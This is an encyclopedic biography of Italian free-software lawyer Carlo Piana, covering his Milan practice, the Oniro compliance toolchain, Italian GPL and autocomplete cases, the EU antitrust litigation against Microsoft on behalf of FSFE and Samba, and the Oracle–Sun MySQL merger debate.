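# Carlo Piana: Italian free-software lawyer and former chair of the Open Source Initiative

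## Legal training, practice in Milan and the founding of Array

Carlo Piana (born 1968) is an Italian lawyer who practises information technology law in Milan. He works mainly on free and open-source software, handling its licences, related contracts, and disputes over breaches of either. He represented two free-software clients in the European Union's antitrust case against Microsoft. He later chaired the board of the Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, when it adopted a definition of open-source AI.

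### Free software, open source and licences

Programmers write software as source code, text that people can read and edit. Computers usually run a translated version that is hard for people to understand and even harder to change. Copyright gives a program's author the exclusive right to copy, alter and distribute it. A software licence gives other people permission to do these things.

Most commercial licences let the customer do little more than run the program. The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), a non-profit that dates from 2001 and promotes free software, defines such software by four freedoms: to use, study, modify and copy it (FSFE, 2011). "Free" refers to these freedoms, not the price, so a developer may charge for a copy.

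"Open source" and "free software" refer to nearly the same set of programs. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit based in California, maintains the Open Source Definition and approves the licences that meet it. These licences give users the same rights as free software does to use, study, change and share the programs. People who prefer the term "free software" want to stress the user's freedom.

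Licences differ in their conditions. The GNU General Public License (GPL), one of the most widely used, allows anyone to change a program and pass it on, but whoever distributes a changed version must do so under the same licence and make the source code available. They must also keep the copyright notice and state that they modified the program. Someone who breaks these conditions loses the permission and infringes copyright. Permissive licences, such as the Apache License, have fewer conditions and allow others to put the code into a closed product.

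### From a general IT practice to free software

The main source for Piana's early career is his own *Professional Curriculum Vitae*, which has entries up to 2014. He took his law degree at the University of Milan in 1992 and joined the law firm Studio Legale Sutti as a trainee in 1993. The Milan bar admitted him on 24 July 1997, and that year he became a partner at Sutti, where he headed the IT department. He left in 2000 to found Studio Legale Tamos Piana & Partners and stayed there until 2008. Only this last post has outside support. LXer's *Interview with Carlo Piana*, a news item about the €899 million fine that the European Commission imposed on Microsoft in 2008, introduces him as a partner at that firm.

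Piana's own list of his early work includes advising the Province of Pavia on software security and advising an organ donors' association and a doctors' guild on data protection. He also litigated over public procurement. His articles from 1999 and 2000 cover domain names, privacy rules and the millennium bug, and his first title on free software is from 2002.

Piana first came to free software as a user. In an interview with Galoppini (2007), in *Italian Open Source Advocate*, he recalled switching in 2000 from OS/2, an IBM operating system in which he saw no future, to GNU/Linux. He looked for help in a local user group, where he met Stefano Maffulli of FSFE, who later brought him into the Microsoft case.

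Piana dates his first business clients in the internet and open-source sector to 2001, and his advice on adopting the GPL and combining different licences to 2004. The later date probably better marks when his hobby became a practice, because he also took on the Microsoft case that year. He told Galoppini that the case forced him to learn the subject fast and that he then began helping other people with their legal questions.

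According to his CV, he then took on larger assignments. In 2006 and 2007 he advised the Software Freedom Law Center, an American legal organisation, on version 3 of the GPL. In 2008 he became outside general counsel to both FSFE and Fluendo, a Spanish multimedia software group. Oracle retained him in 2009 for his knowledge of the GPL when it needed merger clearance to buy Sun Microsystems. The Open Source Initiative's director profile, *Carlo Piana*, also lists Debian, The Document Foundation and the Blender Foundation among his clients, some of whom he advises for little or no fee.

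### Array

Piana's present firm is Array. In his CV, he dates it to 2008 and describes it as a network of independent Italian lawyers in which he is a sole practitioner. According to Array's description of itself, published by OpenChain (2019), the group was founded in 2009 and "reborn" in 2014 as a "loosely knit law firm". The 2008 date may refer to Piana's departure from his old firm and the 2009 date to the forming of the group, but neither source confirms this.

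Array's name is a joke on the programming term for an ordered set of separate items. The firm describes itself as a "networked team" and lists six partners: Piana, Alberto Pianon, Giovanni Battista Gallus, Francesco Paolo Micozzi, Guglielmo Troiano and Simone Aliprandi. It also lists Michela Pintus and Alba Calia, but not as partners. The firm works on software, contracts, criminal law, data protection, online services and e-commerce, and trademarks and domain names. Piana's own focus is narrower, and his speaker's biography for the free-software conference SFSCON, *Carlo Piana*, emphasizes software licensing, antitrust, procurement, contracts and privacy.

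### Compliance work and the Oniro toolchain

Much of an open-source lawyer's work is done outside court, including licence compliance. A smart thermostat, for example, may ship with thousands of software components that other people wrote, each under its own licence. Compliance means finding out which licences apply and meeting their conditions before the product goes on sale. In June 2019, Array became the second partner in Italy of OpenChain, a Linux Foundation project that promotes a common standard for this process.

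The most fully documented example of Array's compliance work is Oniro, an open-source operating system for connected devices that the Eclipse Foundation hosts. Oniro had to conform to OpenChain from the start, and checking it by hand would have taken far too long, so a set of programs, called a toolchain, automated much of the job. The Open Source Initiative calls Piana "one of the designers" of the toolchain. FOSDEM's *Alberto Pianon* (2023), a speaker's page at a Brussels developers' conference, lists his partner Pianon as the project lead. Pianon is a lawyer who also programs and had by then spent five years developing such tools, so Piana's part is best understood as a share in a joint design.

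The Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse Oniro Compliance Toolchain* describes the process. Oniro's developers assemble the system with Yocto, a build tool that follows layers of "recipes". One layer can override another, so nobody can be sure what code a device will contain until the build has run. The toolchain therefore first builds every version of the system, one for each type of device. A program called TinfoilHat then gathers each component's source code into one package, together with the variations for particular devices. Otherwise, the auditors would have to review a separate package for each component on each device.

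Next, Aliens4Friends compares the packages with those in Debian, a large and long-established free operating system. A package with no good match is an "alien". Early in a release cycle, aliens go straight to the auditors, while familiar packages wait for a scheduled run, such as a weekly one. Two existing scanners, ScanCode and Fossology, search the code for licence information, and the human audit team then checks their findings. The full process cannot run too often, because the scanners can take a lot of time and computing power, extra hardware would only partly help, and a constant stream of new packages would overwhelm the auditors. The toolchain then compiles the auditors' conclusions into a software bill of materials, an inventory of components and licences that any device maker using Oniro can reuse.

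The licences may also conflict, with two of them setting conditions that nobody can satisfy in the same program. The Eclipse proposal listed an automatic check for such conflicts as a planned feature. In *Continuous Compliance, the Open Source Way*, Pianon (2022) outlined a way to do this by writing down the rules on which licences can go together, then querying a map of the software's dependencies for breaches. By February 2023, Piana and Pianon reported in *A complete compliance toolchain for Yocto projects* that they could identify every file in the finished system, work out its licence from the source files behind it and find potential conflicts.

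The developers met the same problem in their own code. They wrote Aliens4Friends from scratch, so they could choose the permissive Apache License for it. But TinfoilHat uses a Yocto library, so they had to release it under version 2 of the GPL.

### Four Italian cases

The earliest case is Zignago v Unisys, in which Piana lists himself as "of counsel" between 1996 and 1999. He describes it as the first and possibly the only Italian decision on the millennium bug, the failure of programs that stored years as two digits and could not distinguish 2000 from 1900. The only source for this account is his CV, which gives neither the side he acted for nor the result.

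Much more is known about the dispute over Google's autocomplete function. Piana's client was an entrepreneur who ran courses in personal finance. When anyone typed the man's name into the search box, Google proposed adding the Italian words for "fraud" and "fraudster". The client asked for the removal of these suggestions and, when Google did not act, applied to the Milan court for an urgent order. He won in January 2011. Google challenged the order, and a panel of the same court, the Tribunale di Milano (2011), rejected the challenge on 24 March. (EDRi's *Italian court found Google responsible for search suggestions to users* (2011), which names Piana as the man's lawyer, has 31 March.)

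The legal question was whether Google could rely on the European rules that shield hosting companies from liability for what others put online. Google argued that autocomplete merely reflected what users had searched for most often. Out-Law quoted Piana as replying that "this is content produced by them", even if by automated means, and that Google already filtered out some terms connected with copyright infringement. The judges agreed with his conclusion for slightly different reasons. They accepted that Google was a host and not a content provider, but held it liable for the harm because the pairing of words came from software that Google had designed and chosen to use for commercial reasons. The lack of anything offensive in the search results did not help Google, because the judges thought most users would see the suggestion, draw their conclusion and never click.

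Piana describes the ruling as reportedly the first of its kind to survive an appeal, which is fair if "appeal" covers a review by the same court in urgent proceedings. The Milan court did not follow it in a later case, which two non-profit associations and their president brought over words such as "scam" and "sect". Portolano Cavallo's *Google not liable for autocomplete and related searches results, Italian court rules* calls the court's approach in that case completely different. According to WILMap's *Paoletti et all v. Google, 68306/12*, a Stanford database entry, the court reasoned that Google only measures the popularity of search terms and provides a caching service, which the law exempts from liability.

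The action against Microsoft failed outright. ADUC, an Italian consumer association, filed it in Milan on 24 January 2011 on behalf of buyers who had to take Windows with a new computer, did not want it, and could not get their money back. Microsoft's licence promised a refund, but Piana explained in *Aduc files class action against Microsoft* that manufacturers sent customers to Microsoft, which did not reply. He argued that Microsoft should pay because it wrote the promise and earned the high margins. He described the legal team as much larger than himself and wrote that he had "just added some salt to a dish others have cooked".

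The court dismissed the class action on 20 October 2011 without ruling on the refund question. Italian class actions must first pass an admissibility stage, and this one failed because Microsoft was not a party to the buyer's contract (Principe 2012, *Italian Class Actions. An Update*). Consumers did better against the manufacturers. An FSFE wiki page lists a case against HP, brought by an ADUC consultant, in which the buyer won in 2007, on appeal in 2010 and before Italy's supreme court in 2014.

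Piana's clearest success in Italy concerned the GPL itself. Ovation, a small company in the Venice area, sold Dynamic Content for Elementor, an add-on for building WordPress websites, under version 3 of the licence. Two of its former developers, Marco Poglie and Francesco Pesce, released a rival product, E-Addons, through Pesce's company Nerds Farm. (FOSS Force (2021) calls the two men former employees; in court Ovation relied on a consultancy arrangement.) The GPL allowed them to build on Ovation's code, but not to leave out Ovation's name and the fact that they had modified the program. Ovation went to court, represented by Piana, Pianon and Raffaella Mainardi, a Venice lawyer.

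The developers replied that they had written both programs, and that any overlap came from their personal style. Judge Lina Tosi rejected this in the Court of Venice's *Order* (2021), issued on 13 December. She compared them to a novelist who has sold the rights to one book and cannot reuse its chapters in the next. She found about 8,200 identical lines in a program of some 300,000, which is under 3 per cent, but for her the test was whether the shared code exceeded a certain minimum, however much the rest differed. Since the developers had not corrected the violation after Ovation's formal notice, their licence had ended. She gave them seven days to withdraw E-Addons or remove all but 500 of the shared lines, or face a fine of €100 a day, rising to €300. She also ordered them to publish the ruling on their website and pay €5,000 towards Ovation's legal fees.

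This was an interim order, and a separate suit over who owned the program was still pending. Ovation nevertheless announced the order in Dynamic.ooo's *Groundbreaking acknowledgment of Free Software in Italy* (2021) as the first in Italy to protect the GPL. Piana's candidate page for the OSI board election, the Open Source Initiative's *Carlo Piana*, also says he had a part in the first Italian decision to enforce an open-source licence. Both statements come from interested parties, though the one comparable dispute on record does not contradict them. It concerned GlobaLeaks, a program for anonymous whistleblowers, which Italy's anti-corruption authority had republished under a different licence. It also went to court, but the parties settled, according to a conference programme, Calendify's *Legal and Policy Issues*.

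## Counsel to FSFE and the Samba Team in the EU Microsoft case

The case that drew Piana into free-software law in 2004 ran longer than any of his Italian cases. It concerned the way computers in an office exchange data. Suppose a firm with thirty Windows PCs needs a server to store shared files, run the printers and check passwords. It can buy a Windows server or install Samba, free software that lets a GNU/Linux machine do the same work. The PCs will only work properly with the Samba server if it sends the same messages a Windows server would. Microsoft kept many of the rules for these messages to itself, so Samba's developers, known as the Samba Team, had to infer them from recorded traffic between Windows machines.

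A set of such rules is called a protocol. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, used the term "interoperability information" for what Samba lacked. The Court of First Instance (2007), which heard Microsoft's appeal, quoted the definition as "complete and accurate specifications for all the protocols" that Windows servers use to share files and printers and to manage users and groups. A specification describes what a program must achieve, and source code is one way of achieving it. The Commission did not ask Microsoft for source code. FSFE compares interoperability information to the dictionaries and grammar books of a human language.

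Microsoft had more than 90 per cent of the market for PC operating systems, so a server that worked badly with Windows would work badly with most PCs. By the Commission's conservative estimate, Microsoft also had at least 60 per cent of the market for "work group" servers, which handle everyday office tasks. Novell had 10 to 25 per cent, and Linux and Unix vendors had 5 to 15 per cent each. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 May 2004* (2007), the official summary of its case, explains how withholding the information could shrink rivals' shares further. Customers cared about security and reliability, but a rival that was better on both could still lose the sale because Microsoft's server worked better with Windows PCs.

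### The complaint and the 2004 decision

Sun Microsystems started the case. In September 1998 it asked Microsoft for the information needed to make its Solaris operating system work with Active Directory, the Windows service that stores details of a network's users. Microsoft replied that it had already published this information for all developers, and Sun complained to the Commission in December.

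FSFE joined the case three years later, before Piana worked for it. According to FSFE's chronology of the case, *European Commission vs Microsoft*, it obtained third-party status in December 2001, which gave it access to the non-confidential documents. In January 2002, FSFE told the Commission that Microsoft's protocols depended on one another, so developers needed all of them, and that royalties could make disclosure useless to free software. The Samba Team wrote in August 2003 that it could not sign Microsoft's existing licences because they required a royalty for each client.

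Microsoft presented Samba's existence as proof that competitors could manage without documentation. Jeremy Allison, one of Samba's main developers, responded on FSFE's behalf at a Commission hearing in November 2003 by explaining how the missing documentation held the project back. Samba's creator, Andrew Tridgell (2007), gives Allison and Volker Lendecke, another Samba developer, most of the credit for this early stage in *Freeing up the Windows workgroup protocols*. He also thanks Piana for making sense of European antitrust law. But Piana says he joined FSFE's legal team in 2004, so most of his help probably came after the investigation.

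On 24 March 2004, the Commission found that Microsoft had abused its dominant position in two ways. (The heading of the official summary gives the date as 24 May, but its text and the court both give March.) Microsoft had refused to supply interoperability information since October 1998, and had made customers take Windows Media Player with Windows since May 1999. The Commission fined it €497,196,304. It started from about €166 million, doubled that to deter a company of Microsoft's size, and added 50% because the infringement had lasted five and a half years.

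Microsoft had to offer a version of Windows without the media player. It also had to disclose the specifications, on "reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms, to any company that wanted to compete in work group servers. It could charge for them, but the price could not include their "strategic value", meaning what a rival would pay only because its product had to work with Windows. The parties argued about these terms for the next eight years.

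Microsoft mainly argued that disclosure would amount to licensing its intellectual property. The European Commission replied that an owner's interest in its rights could not by itself justify refusing disclosure in such exceptional circumstances. Nobody could clone Windows from the specifications, and other software companies commonly disclosed such information. The Commission did not rule on whether Microsoft's intellectual property claims were valid.

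### Intervening for FSFE

In June 2004 Microsoft asked the Court of First Instance to annul the decision (case T-201/04) and to suspend it in the meantime. The Commission was now the defendant, and outsiders could take part only as interveners, who could support one side with arguments and evidence but could not widen the dispute. This limit affected Piana in the later case over the penalty. He disagreed with the Commission's concession that patented protocols were presumably innovative but, as he put it, "we could only take the case from where the Commission left it".

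Piana, then a partner in his own Milan firm, represented FSFE. The court admitted FSFE to the suspension proceedings in July 2004, and at the hearing on 30 September FSFE also spoke for Samba. In December the court refused to suspend the decision, so Microsoft had to comply while its appeal continued. FSFE's chronology lists 23 November 2005 as the date the court admitted FSFE to the main case, but its news archive lists that as the date FSFE applied.

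By then the Commission had lost several of its most useful allies, because Microsoft had settled with Sun, Novell and the CCIA, an industry association. Together, the three had supplied much of the technical evidence. According to Tridgell, Microsoft's settlements during the appeal totalled about $3.6 billion. Allison worked for Novell, so he also had to withdraw, and Lendecke and Tridgell took over the technical side.

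Tridgell writes that Piana led the intervention and did most of the hard work before the five-day hearing in April 2006. Tridgell addressed the 13 judges jointly with Ronald Alepin, an expert witness. Lendecke had been due to speak instead of Tridgell, but the hearing fell in the same week as a Samba conference that Lendecke organised. FSFE's share of the work consisted of filing briefs, advising at meetings and defending the Commission's position in the press. The other main figure at FSFE was its president, Georg Greve. An FSFE insider quoted in Linux Today's *FSFE's Antitrust Victory With Samba* described the organisation's share as "mostly Georg Greve and Carlo Piana".

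Microsoft was required to comply with the Commission's decision in the meantime. In November 2005 the Commission found Microsoft's documentation inaccurate and incomplete and its prices unreasonable. Two months later Microsoft offered to license part of the Windows source code for reference. FSFE and the Samba Team called the offer "grossly inadequate" because the decision required specifications.

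The court gave judgment on 17 September 2007. Microsoft had argued that disclosure would give its competitors a "free ride", and that they could use reverse engineering as Samba had. Piana dismissed the Samba point as a "lame excuse", according to *Carlo Piana and the EU Antitrust Case Against Microsoft*, the Software Freedom Law Center's notes to a 2009 interview. In court, FSFE argued that Linux products posed no competitive threat in the work group server market, according to a passage of the judgment that Terekhov posted to a mailing list in *Re: EU anti-trust case, FSFE, Samba* (2007). This argument made sense because Samba's existence would help Microsoft's case only if Samba could compete effectively.

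The court upheld the Commission's findings on both abuses and left the fine unchanged. It found that rivals could not compete on an equal footing without the information, and that the refusal risked eliminating competition and harmed consumers by holding back technical development. SCL, a British society for technology law, thought the finding on technical development was perhaps the most controversial part of the judgment. Microsoft won only on the monitoring trustee, an independent expert the Commission had ordered it to accept to check its compliance. SCL's *Microsoft v EU Commission* (2007) reports that the court annulled parts of this arrangement because they had no basis in Community law. Microsoft had to pay 80 per cent of the legal costs of FSFE and others, according to *EU Court Holds the Antitrust Line Against Microsoft*.

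### The Samba agreement

The judgment did not give the developers any documents. In October 2007 Microsoft published two licences. One gave access to the specifications for a single payment of €10,000, with no rights to Microsoft's patents. The other added a patent licence for continuing royalties. Tridgell describes the royalties as a charge per copy, and FSFE gives the rate as 0.4 per cent of revenue.

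Per-copy royalties do not work with the GPL, Samba's licence. Anyone who receives a GPL program may copy it and pass it on without telling its developers, so the Samba Team cannot count the copies or pay for each one. Requiring users to pay Microsoft for each copy they passed on would take away the freedom to share that the GPL is meant to guarantee. The royalties could also be large for software that people download for free. LWN, a Linux news site, carried an estimate that one earlier Microsoft licence would have cost a free print server $8 per download.

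A flat fee avoided the counting, but €10,000 is a lot of money for a small project, and Microsoft insisted on keeping the specifications confidential, while Samba publishes all its code. To solve both problems, the Software Freedom Law Center set up the Protocol Freedom Information Foundation (PFIF) in Delaware to hold the licence. PFIF signed on 20 December 2007. Developers from any free-software project can become its subcontractors, who promise confidentiality, read the specifications and write their own code from them. They may release that code, including their explanatory comments, under the GPL. Developers who leave are free of the confidentiality terms after three months.

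Tridgell's *The PFIF Agreement* (2007) and FSFE's *EU antitrust case over* (2007) both give the fee as €10,000. The Software Freedom Law Center's interview notes give it as US$10,000, which looks like a mistake.

According to the same notes, Piana negotiated GPL-compatible terms with the Center's help. Tridgell wrote that he led the talks himself, with Piana and Eben Moglen of the Software Freedom Law Center as legal advisers. The monitoring trustee, Neil Barrett, had put Tridgell in touch with Craig Shank, who ran Microsoft's protocol licensing. They went through eight drafts and made about 50 changes. Tridgell wrote his account on the day of the signing and explained individual changes in detail, so it is the better guide to who did what. In his CV, Piana claims a different role, as president of PFIF's board from 2007.

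The agreement did not include a patent licence because the Commission did not believe it could force Microsoft to license its patents for a flat fee. The Samba Team settled for a list of the patents that Microsoft considered relevant, which developers could study and design around. Microsoft had to provide the list and promised not to enforce any other patents against anyone who developed or distributed an implementation of the protocols. It could add new patents to the list later, but only with plenty of warning. Piana told FSFE that Microsoft had never before said exactly which patents it meant. He called the agreement "the best solution possible" in the circumstances and insisted that it was compliance with the Commission's remedies, not a settlement.

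Microsoft had separately pledged not to enforce its patents against non-commercial open-source projects. Tridgell wrote that Samba had not asked for this pledge and would not rely on it. Free-software licences allow commercial use, but the pledge would not have protected a company that sold servers with Samba on them.

### The €899 million penalty

On 27 February 2008, the Commission fined Microsoft a further €899 million on the grounds that it had charged unreasonable rates for the information before introducing the flat fee. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union (2012), the fine covered the period from 21 June 2006 to 21 October 2007. FSFE counted it as the third in the same investigation, after fines of €497 million and €280 million, for a total of €1.676 billion.

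Microsoft challenged the penalty in May 2008, in case T-167/08. Piana represented both FSFE and the Samba Team, which this time intervened in its own name. IBM, Red Hat and Oracle also joined on the Commission's side. In his CV, Piana describes himself as "sole counsel for two intervening parties" in the litigation from 2004 to 2012. That is accurate for the second case, but in the first the court listed FSFE as an intervener, with Piana as its only lawyer, and did not list the Samba Team. The CV lists him as still FSFE's general counsel in 2014, ten years after he joined its legal team.

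The hearing took place in Luxembourg on 24 May 2011, before three judges. The fullest accounts come from FSFE and its then president, Gerloff, in *Samba case hearing*, and neither is a neutral source. Microsoft complained that the Commission had never explained what a "reasonable" price was. The Commission's lawyer, Nicholas Kahn, replied that Microsoft had managed to comply within weeks of losing its appeal in 2007, and compared the company to a gambler who doubles a losing bet and then wants the money back. The court ruled on 27 June 2012. SCL's *Microsoft v EU Commission – Latest Instalment* (2012) reports that Microsoft had drawn up pricing principles with the Commission and could therefore judge for itself whether its rates were reasonable.

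Most of the argument was about innovation. Microsoft said its protocols were innovative and therefore worth a substantial fee. Piana told the judges that "the information was only valuable because it was kept secret". Tridgell, again the technical expert, said Samba needed only the "mundane information" about how Windows machines communicate. Anything innovative was either in papers that Microsoft's researchers had already published or in the source code, which Samba did not want to see.

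The court agreed that the Commission could test the protocols for novelty and inventive step, two criteria from patent law. Microsoft objected that a trade secret does not have to be inventive. The court accepted this in general, but here the Commission was using the test only to separate the value of the technology itself from the strategic value that Microsoft was not allowed to charge for. Of the 173 technologies the Commission examined, 166 failed the test, and Microsoft did not manage to overturn that assessment. Kramler, a Commission official, adds in lecture slides that Microsoft and its competitors gave away comparable technology without royalties.

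The 173 did not include the patented protocols, because the Commission had already conceded that they were presumably innovative. Microsoft had also argued that anyone who read the specifications would inevitably infringe its patents and so needed a patent licence first. Piana thought this absurd, because a developer might read the documents and give up on the product, find a way around the patent, or decide that the patent was invalid and defend that view in court. The judges reached a similar conclusion, holding that developers were better placed than Microsoft to protect their own interests and could take the risk themselves.

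The General Court, formerly the Court of First Instance, reduced the penalty to €860 million, a cut of just over 4 per cent. It did so because the Commission had accepted, in a letter of 1 June 2005, that Microsoft could restrict the distribution of some open-source products until the judgment in the main case. These products used interoperability information that was neither patented nor inventive. The penalty was for high prices, not for that restriction, but the judges thought that the Commission's tolerance made Microsoft's conduct slightly less serious. In the passage that Courthouse News quotes, they found nothing to suggest that the effects were "other than marginal". FSFE's chronology attributes the cut to a "miscalculation" by the Commission, but the court did not find that.

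The passages on open source mattered more to Piana's clients. The court described open-source developers as among Microsoft's main competitors. It also held that the rates Microsoft offered until 21 October 2007 were enough on their own to make the remedy ineffective for these developers. The Samba Team had told the Commission something similar in 2003.

The interveners' influence on the ruling is hard to separate from the Commission's, but it is directly visible on one point. Microsoft had argued that, because of its patent pledge, the €10,000 licence also gave developers access to patented technology. The court rejected this, partly because Microsoft made the pledge only on 24 October 2007, after the penalty period, and partly because the pledge excluded commercial distribution. Microsoft had admitted the exclusion in its reply to the interveners' pleadings, which Piana says were mainly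 Red Hat's and his own.

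## The law journal and his arguments about licences

Piana helped to start the *International Free and Open Source Software Law Review* (IFOSSLR) while the second Microsoft case was before the court. It published its first issue in London on 13 July 2009. The journal grew out of the European Legal Network, a group of lawyers that FSFE had brought together. According to LWN, the Mozilla and NLnet foundations supported the journal.

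Mitchell, a Scottish QC, coordinated the editorial committee. In the founding editorial, *Foreword and statement of purpose* (July 2009), Mitchell wrote that free software still reminded many people of a crusade, and promised rigorous analysis and no "preaching". FSFE had no editorial control. The network chose the committee's members by consensus and changed them regularly.

Experts reviewed the research articles before publication. According to JOLTS's *About the Journal*, reviewers knew the author's identity but remained anonymous themselves. Hiding the author's identity too would have been a stronger safeguard, because so many specialists in the field belonged to one network. The articles were free to read online, and print copies were also available. Mitchell's editorial carried a Creative Commons licence that allowed copying and faithful translation but no other changes. The journal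 later adopted a freer licence that requires only attribution.

In October 2019 the editors widened the journal's scope beyond software and renamed it the *Journal of Open Law, Technology & Society* (JOLTS). The last issue came out in January 2021. On 7 September 2022 JOLTS announced that it was shutting down and would arrange to preserve its content.

Sources describe Piana's role at the journal differently. His CV calls him a "founding member" and a member of its editorial committee. When the journal was launched, Piana (2009) wrote that he had sat on the fifteen-member committee for the first issue and might do so for the second. The press release he reproduced lists Andrew Katz and Amanda Brock as the editors. Later biographies call Piana an editor, and his candidate page for the Open Source Initiative board says he had been one for fifteen years, which cannot be right because the journal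 lasted only thirteen.

### Free software as a legal category

In 2005 Piana published an essay in Interlex, an Italian online law magazine, on why free software is "a legal phenomenon". He subtitled it "it's still the license, stupid". He argued that the licence makes software free, since the same code can be free or proprietary depending on the terms its owner attaches. By 2024 he no longer thought licences were central for AI. He reached a wider public with his book *Open source, software libero e altre libertà* ("Open source, free software and other freedoms"), which is available as a free PDF. According to his candidate page, Wikimedia's Italian organisation distributed 5,000 copies.

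The Italian Constitutional Court used similar reasoning about licences in a case that Piana covered for the journal in 2010. Piedmont had passed a law stating that the region "prefers free software and programs whose source code can be inspected" when it acquires programs. The national government challenged the law. According to *A landmark decision of the Italian Constitutional Court*, the court ruled on 23 March 2010 that the preference was compatible with free competition.

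The Dutch magazine Computable quotes the key passage, in which the judges held that "free software" describes a legal feature, namely what the licence lets the user do, and not a particular technology, brand or product. A preference for one company's product would shut out its rivals, but any company can offer its own program under a free licence. Piana concluded in *Italian Constitutional Court gives way to Free-Software friendly laws* that a region may give more weight in tenders to bids that offer free software and open standards.

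The victory was narrower than his title suggests. The court struck down two other parts of the law because only the central government could legislate on those matters. *Articles of regional Free Software law violate the Italian Constitution* (2010), a sceptical commentary, adds that a regional law that only states a principle has little practical effect, because it does not specify who must do what or what happens if they fail to.

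In 2014, Piana wrote again about the duties of public bodies, in a long article with Ulf Öberg, also a lawyer. The Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament had asked for the study, and Aliprandi (2014), in *Free Software and Open Standards under the Rules of the European Parliament*, reports that it was open for public comment for a month. The study examined whether Rule 115 of the Parliament's rules of procedure, which requires the Parliament to conduct its activities "with the utmost transparency", obliged it to use free software and open standards.

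In *Ensuring utmost transparency*, Piana and Öberg concede that Rule 115 gives citizens no rights, since an institution's internal rules exist to organise its work. But they argue that the rule is also an "essential procedural requirement", so a court can annul a measure that the Parliament adopts in breach of it. They read the rule together with the EU treaties, which require the institutions to work "as openly as possible", and distinguish this duty from the right to request a document. Someone who requests a document has to know what to ask for and wait for an answer, whereas openness is a continuing duty of the institution. They conclude that the Parliament should choose the most open systems available, and that its rules should make free software and open standards mandatory "whenever possible".

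The last step is the hardest to defend, because a parliament can publish its debates and votes in full using proprietary software. A duty to be open about its work therefore does not obviously determine which programs it must use. The case is stronger for open standards, because citizens may need particular software to read a file in a closed format. The case law that Piana and Öberg cite is also unsettled, as the EU courts had avoided deciding whether a general right to information exists. Piana and Öberg accept that turning the principle into practical guidelines is largely a political matter. Greens/EFA's *Free Software and Open Standards in the European Parliament* is less cautious, answering "Definitely!" to the question of whether the Parliament has to move to free software.

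### Oracle, Sun and MySQL

In 2009 Piana's confidence in the GPL put him at odds with Richard Stallman, the licence's main author. Oracle, the leading seller of proprietary databases for large companies, had agreed to buy Sun Microsystems for $7.4 billion. Sun owned MySQL, a free database used by many websites. Oracle, IBM and Microsoft together took about 85 per cent of database revenue, according to Wolters Kluwer's *A few thoughts on Oracle's Sun takeover and Widenius appeal*. MySQL's share was tiny, but the European Commission thought that being open source made it an important competitor. Opponents of the deal feared that Oracle would neglect MySQL to protect its own product.

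Piana was Oracle's co-counsel in the merger case. He had offered to help its legal team, and explained why in a blog post, "Let the Sun Shine in (Oracle)". He insisted that he was "not a hired gun" and that he turned down cases that went against his beliefs. It was still a professional engagement, and he lists it in his CV among his work for clients, although he does not mention a fee. He later wrote that he had accepted on condition that nobody could tell him what to say.

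The disagreement was about how much protection the GPL gave. Anyone could use MySQL for free under version 2 of the GPL, while companies that wanted to build it into a closed product could pay for a proprietary licence. If Oracle let the free version decline, other developers could copy the code and continue it as a separate project, known as a fork. But only Oracle, as the new copyright owner, would be able to sell proprietary licences.

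In *Letter to Commissioner Neelie Kroes*, written with two campaign groups, Stallman (2009) argued that a fork of MySQL would struggle to pay for its own development. He added that MySQL's licence was limited to version 2 of the GPL, so a fork could not use code from the many projects he expected to move to version 3. Michael "Monty" Widenius, MySQL's co-founder, had already started a fork called MariaDB. Computerworld's *Many open-sourcers back an Oracle takeover of MySQL* (2009) quotes him as saying that one can fork the code but "can't easily duplicate the economic infrastructure around it".

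Piana replied that forks had succeeded before. Joomla, a program for managing websites, had overtaken Mambo, the program it was forked from. When the developers of XFree86, a graphics system, changed its licence, a new project replaced it throughout GNU/Linux within six months. He argued that even the threat of a fork made a project's owner listen to its developers. He called the worry about lost licence income "absolutely frivolous", because a free program has to be popular before anyone will pay for a proprietary licence to it. He cited Linux as evidence that a project could prosper without one strong company behind it.

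Piana was too quick to dismiss MySQL's licence revenue. Henrik Ingo (2009), in *Mr Carlo Piana, Europe's Free Software legal hero, joins as Oracle co-counsel*, welcomed him to the case on behalf of Widenius's company, Monty Program. In a later comment there, Ingo put proprietary licences at roughly half of MySQL's revenue in 2009 and said support subscriptions made up most of the rest. Ingo was on the other side, but his figure is compatible with Piana's remark that a considerable part of the income came from elsewhere. A fork could compete for the subscriptions but would have had no access to the licence income. Another reader questioned Piana's evidence that MySQL and Oracle served different markets. Piana had reported that people at Ingres, another database company, saw Oracle rather than MySQL as their competitor, but Ingres was advertising its product as "An Alternative to MySQL".

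Piana's case against the proposed remedies was stronger. Widenius wanted Oracle to sell MySQL, while a document from the same side suggested releasing it under the Apache License and described software built on GPL code as "infected". Piana objected that this was the language of free software's enemies, and that the Apache License would let anyone turn MySQL into a proprietary product. He also doubted that any buyer could afford MySQL and protect it better than Oracle. LWN pointed out that Widenius and his colleagues had been happy to use the GPL while selling proprietary licences, and had then sold that business to Sun.

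Pamela Jones made much the same case for the deal on Groklaw, a legal news site, and Piana acknowledged the overlap in an update to his own post. Other supporters included Mark Shuttleworth, the founder of Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu version of Linux, and Eben Moglen of the Software Freedom Law Center. Free-software advocates were divided, and the Open Source Initiative's *A Remarkable Reversal* cites Piana's intervention as evidence that they could reasonably disagree. Its author was more surprised by Stallman's letter, because Stallman had promoted the GPL for many years.

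The Commission initially sided with the critics. Its formal objections of 9 November 2009 treated the GPL as inadequate protection for MySQL's users and developers, and Software Freedom Law Center (2009) published Moglen's reply. On 21 January 2010, the Commission cleared the purchase without conditions. Virtualization Review's *Oracle-Sun Deal Gets Green Light* (2010) reports its reasons as being that MySQL and Oracle were not close competitors at the high end, that PostgreSQL was a viable open-source alternative, and that forks could also compete. These reasons overlap with Piana's, but the Commission did not rely on the licence alone. According to Albers (2010), who reported on the fairness of the procedure, it also considered Oracle's public promises to keep MySQL competitive. Computerworld's *European Union clears Oracle's purchase of Sun* says Oracle had pledged to protect MySQL for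 five years.

Widenius appealed against the clearance on 2 July 2010. In his CV, Piana says he represented the Software Freedom Law Center and Canonical as interveners in the case between 2010 and 2014. He does not say which side they supported, but both Moglen and Shuttleworth had backed the deal.

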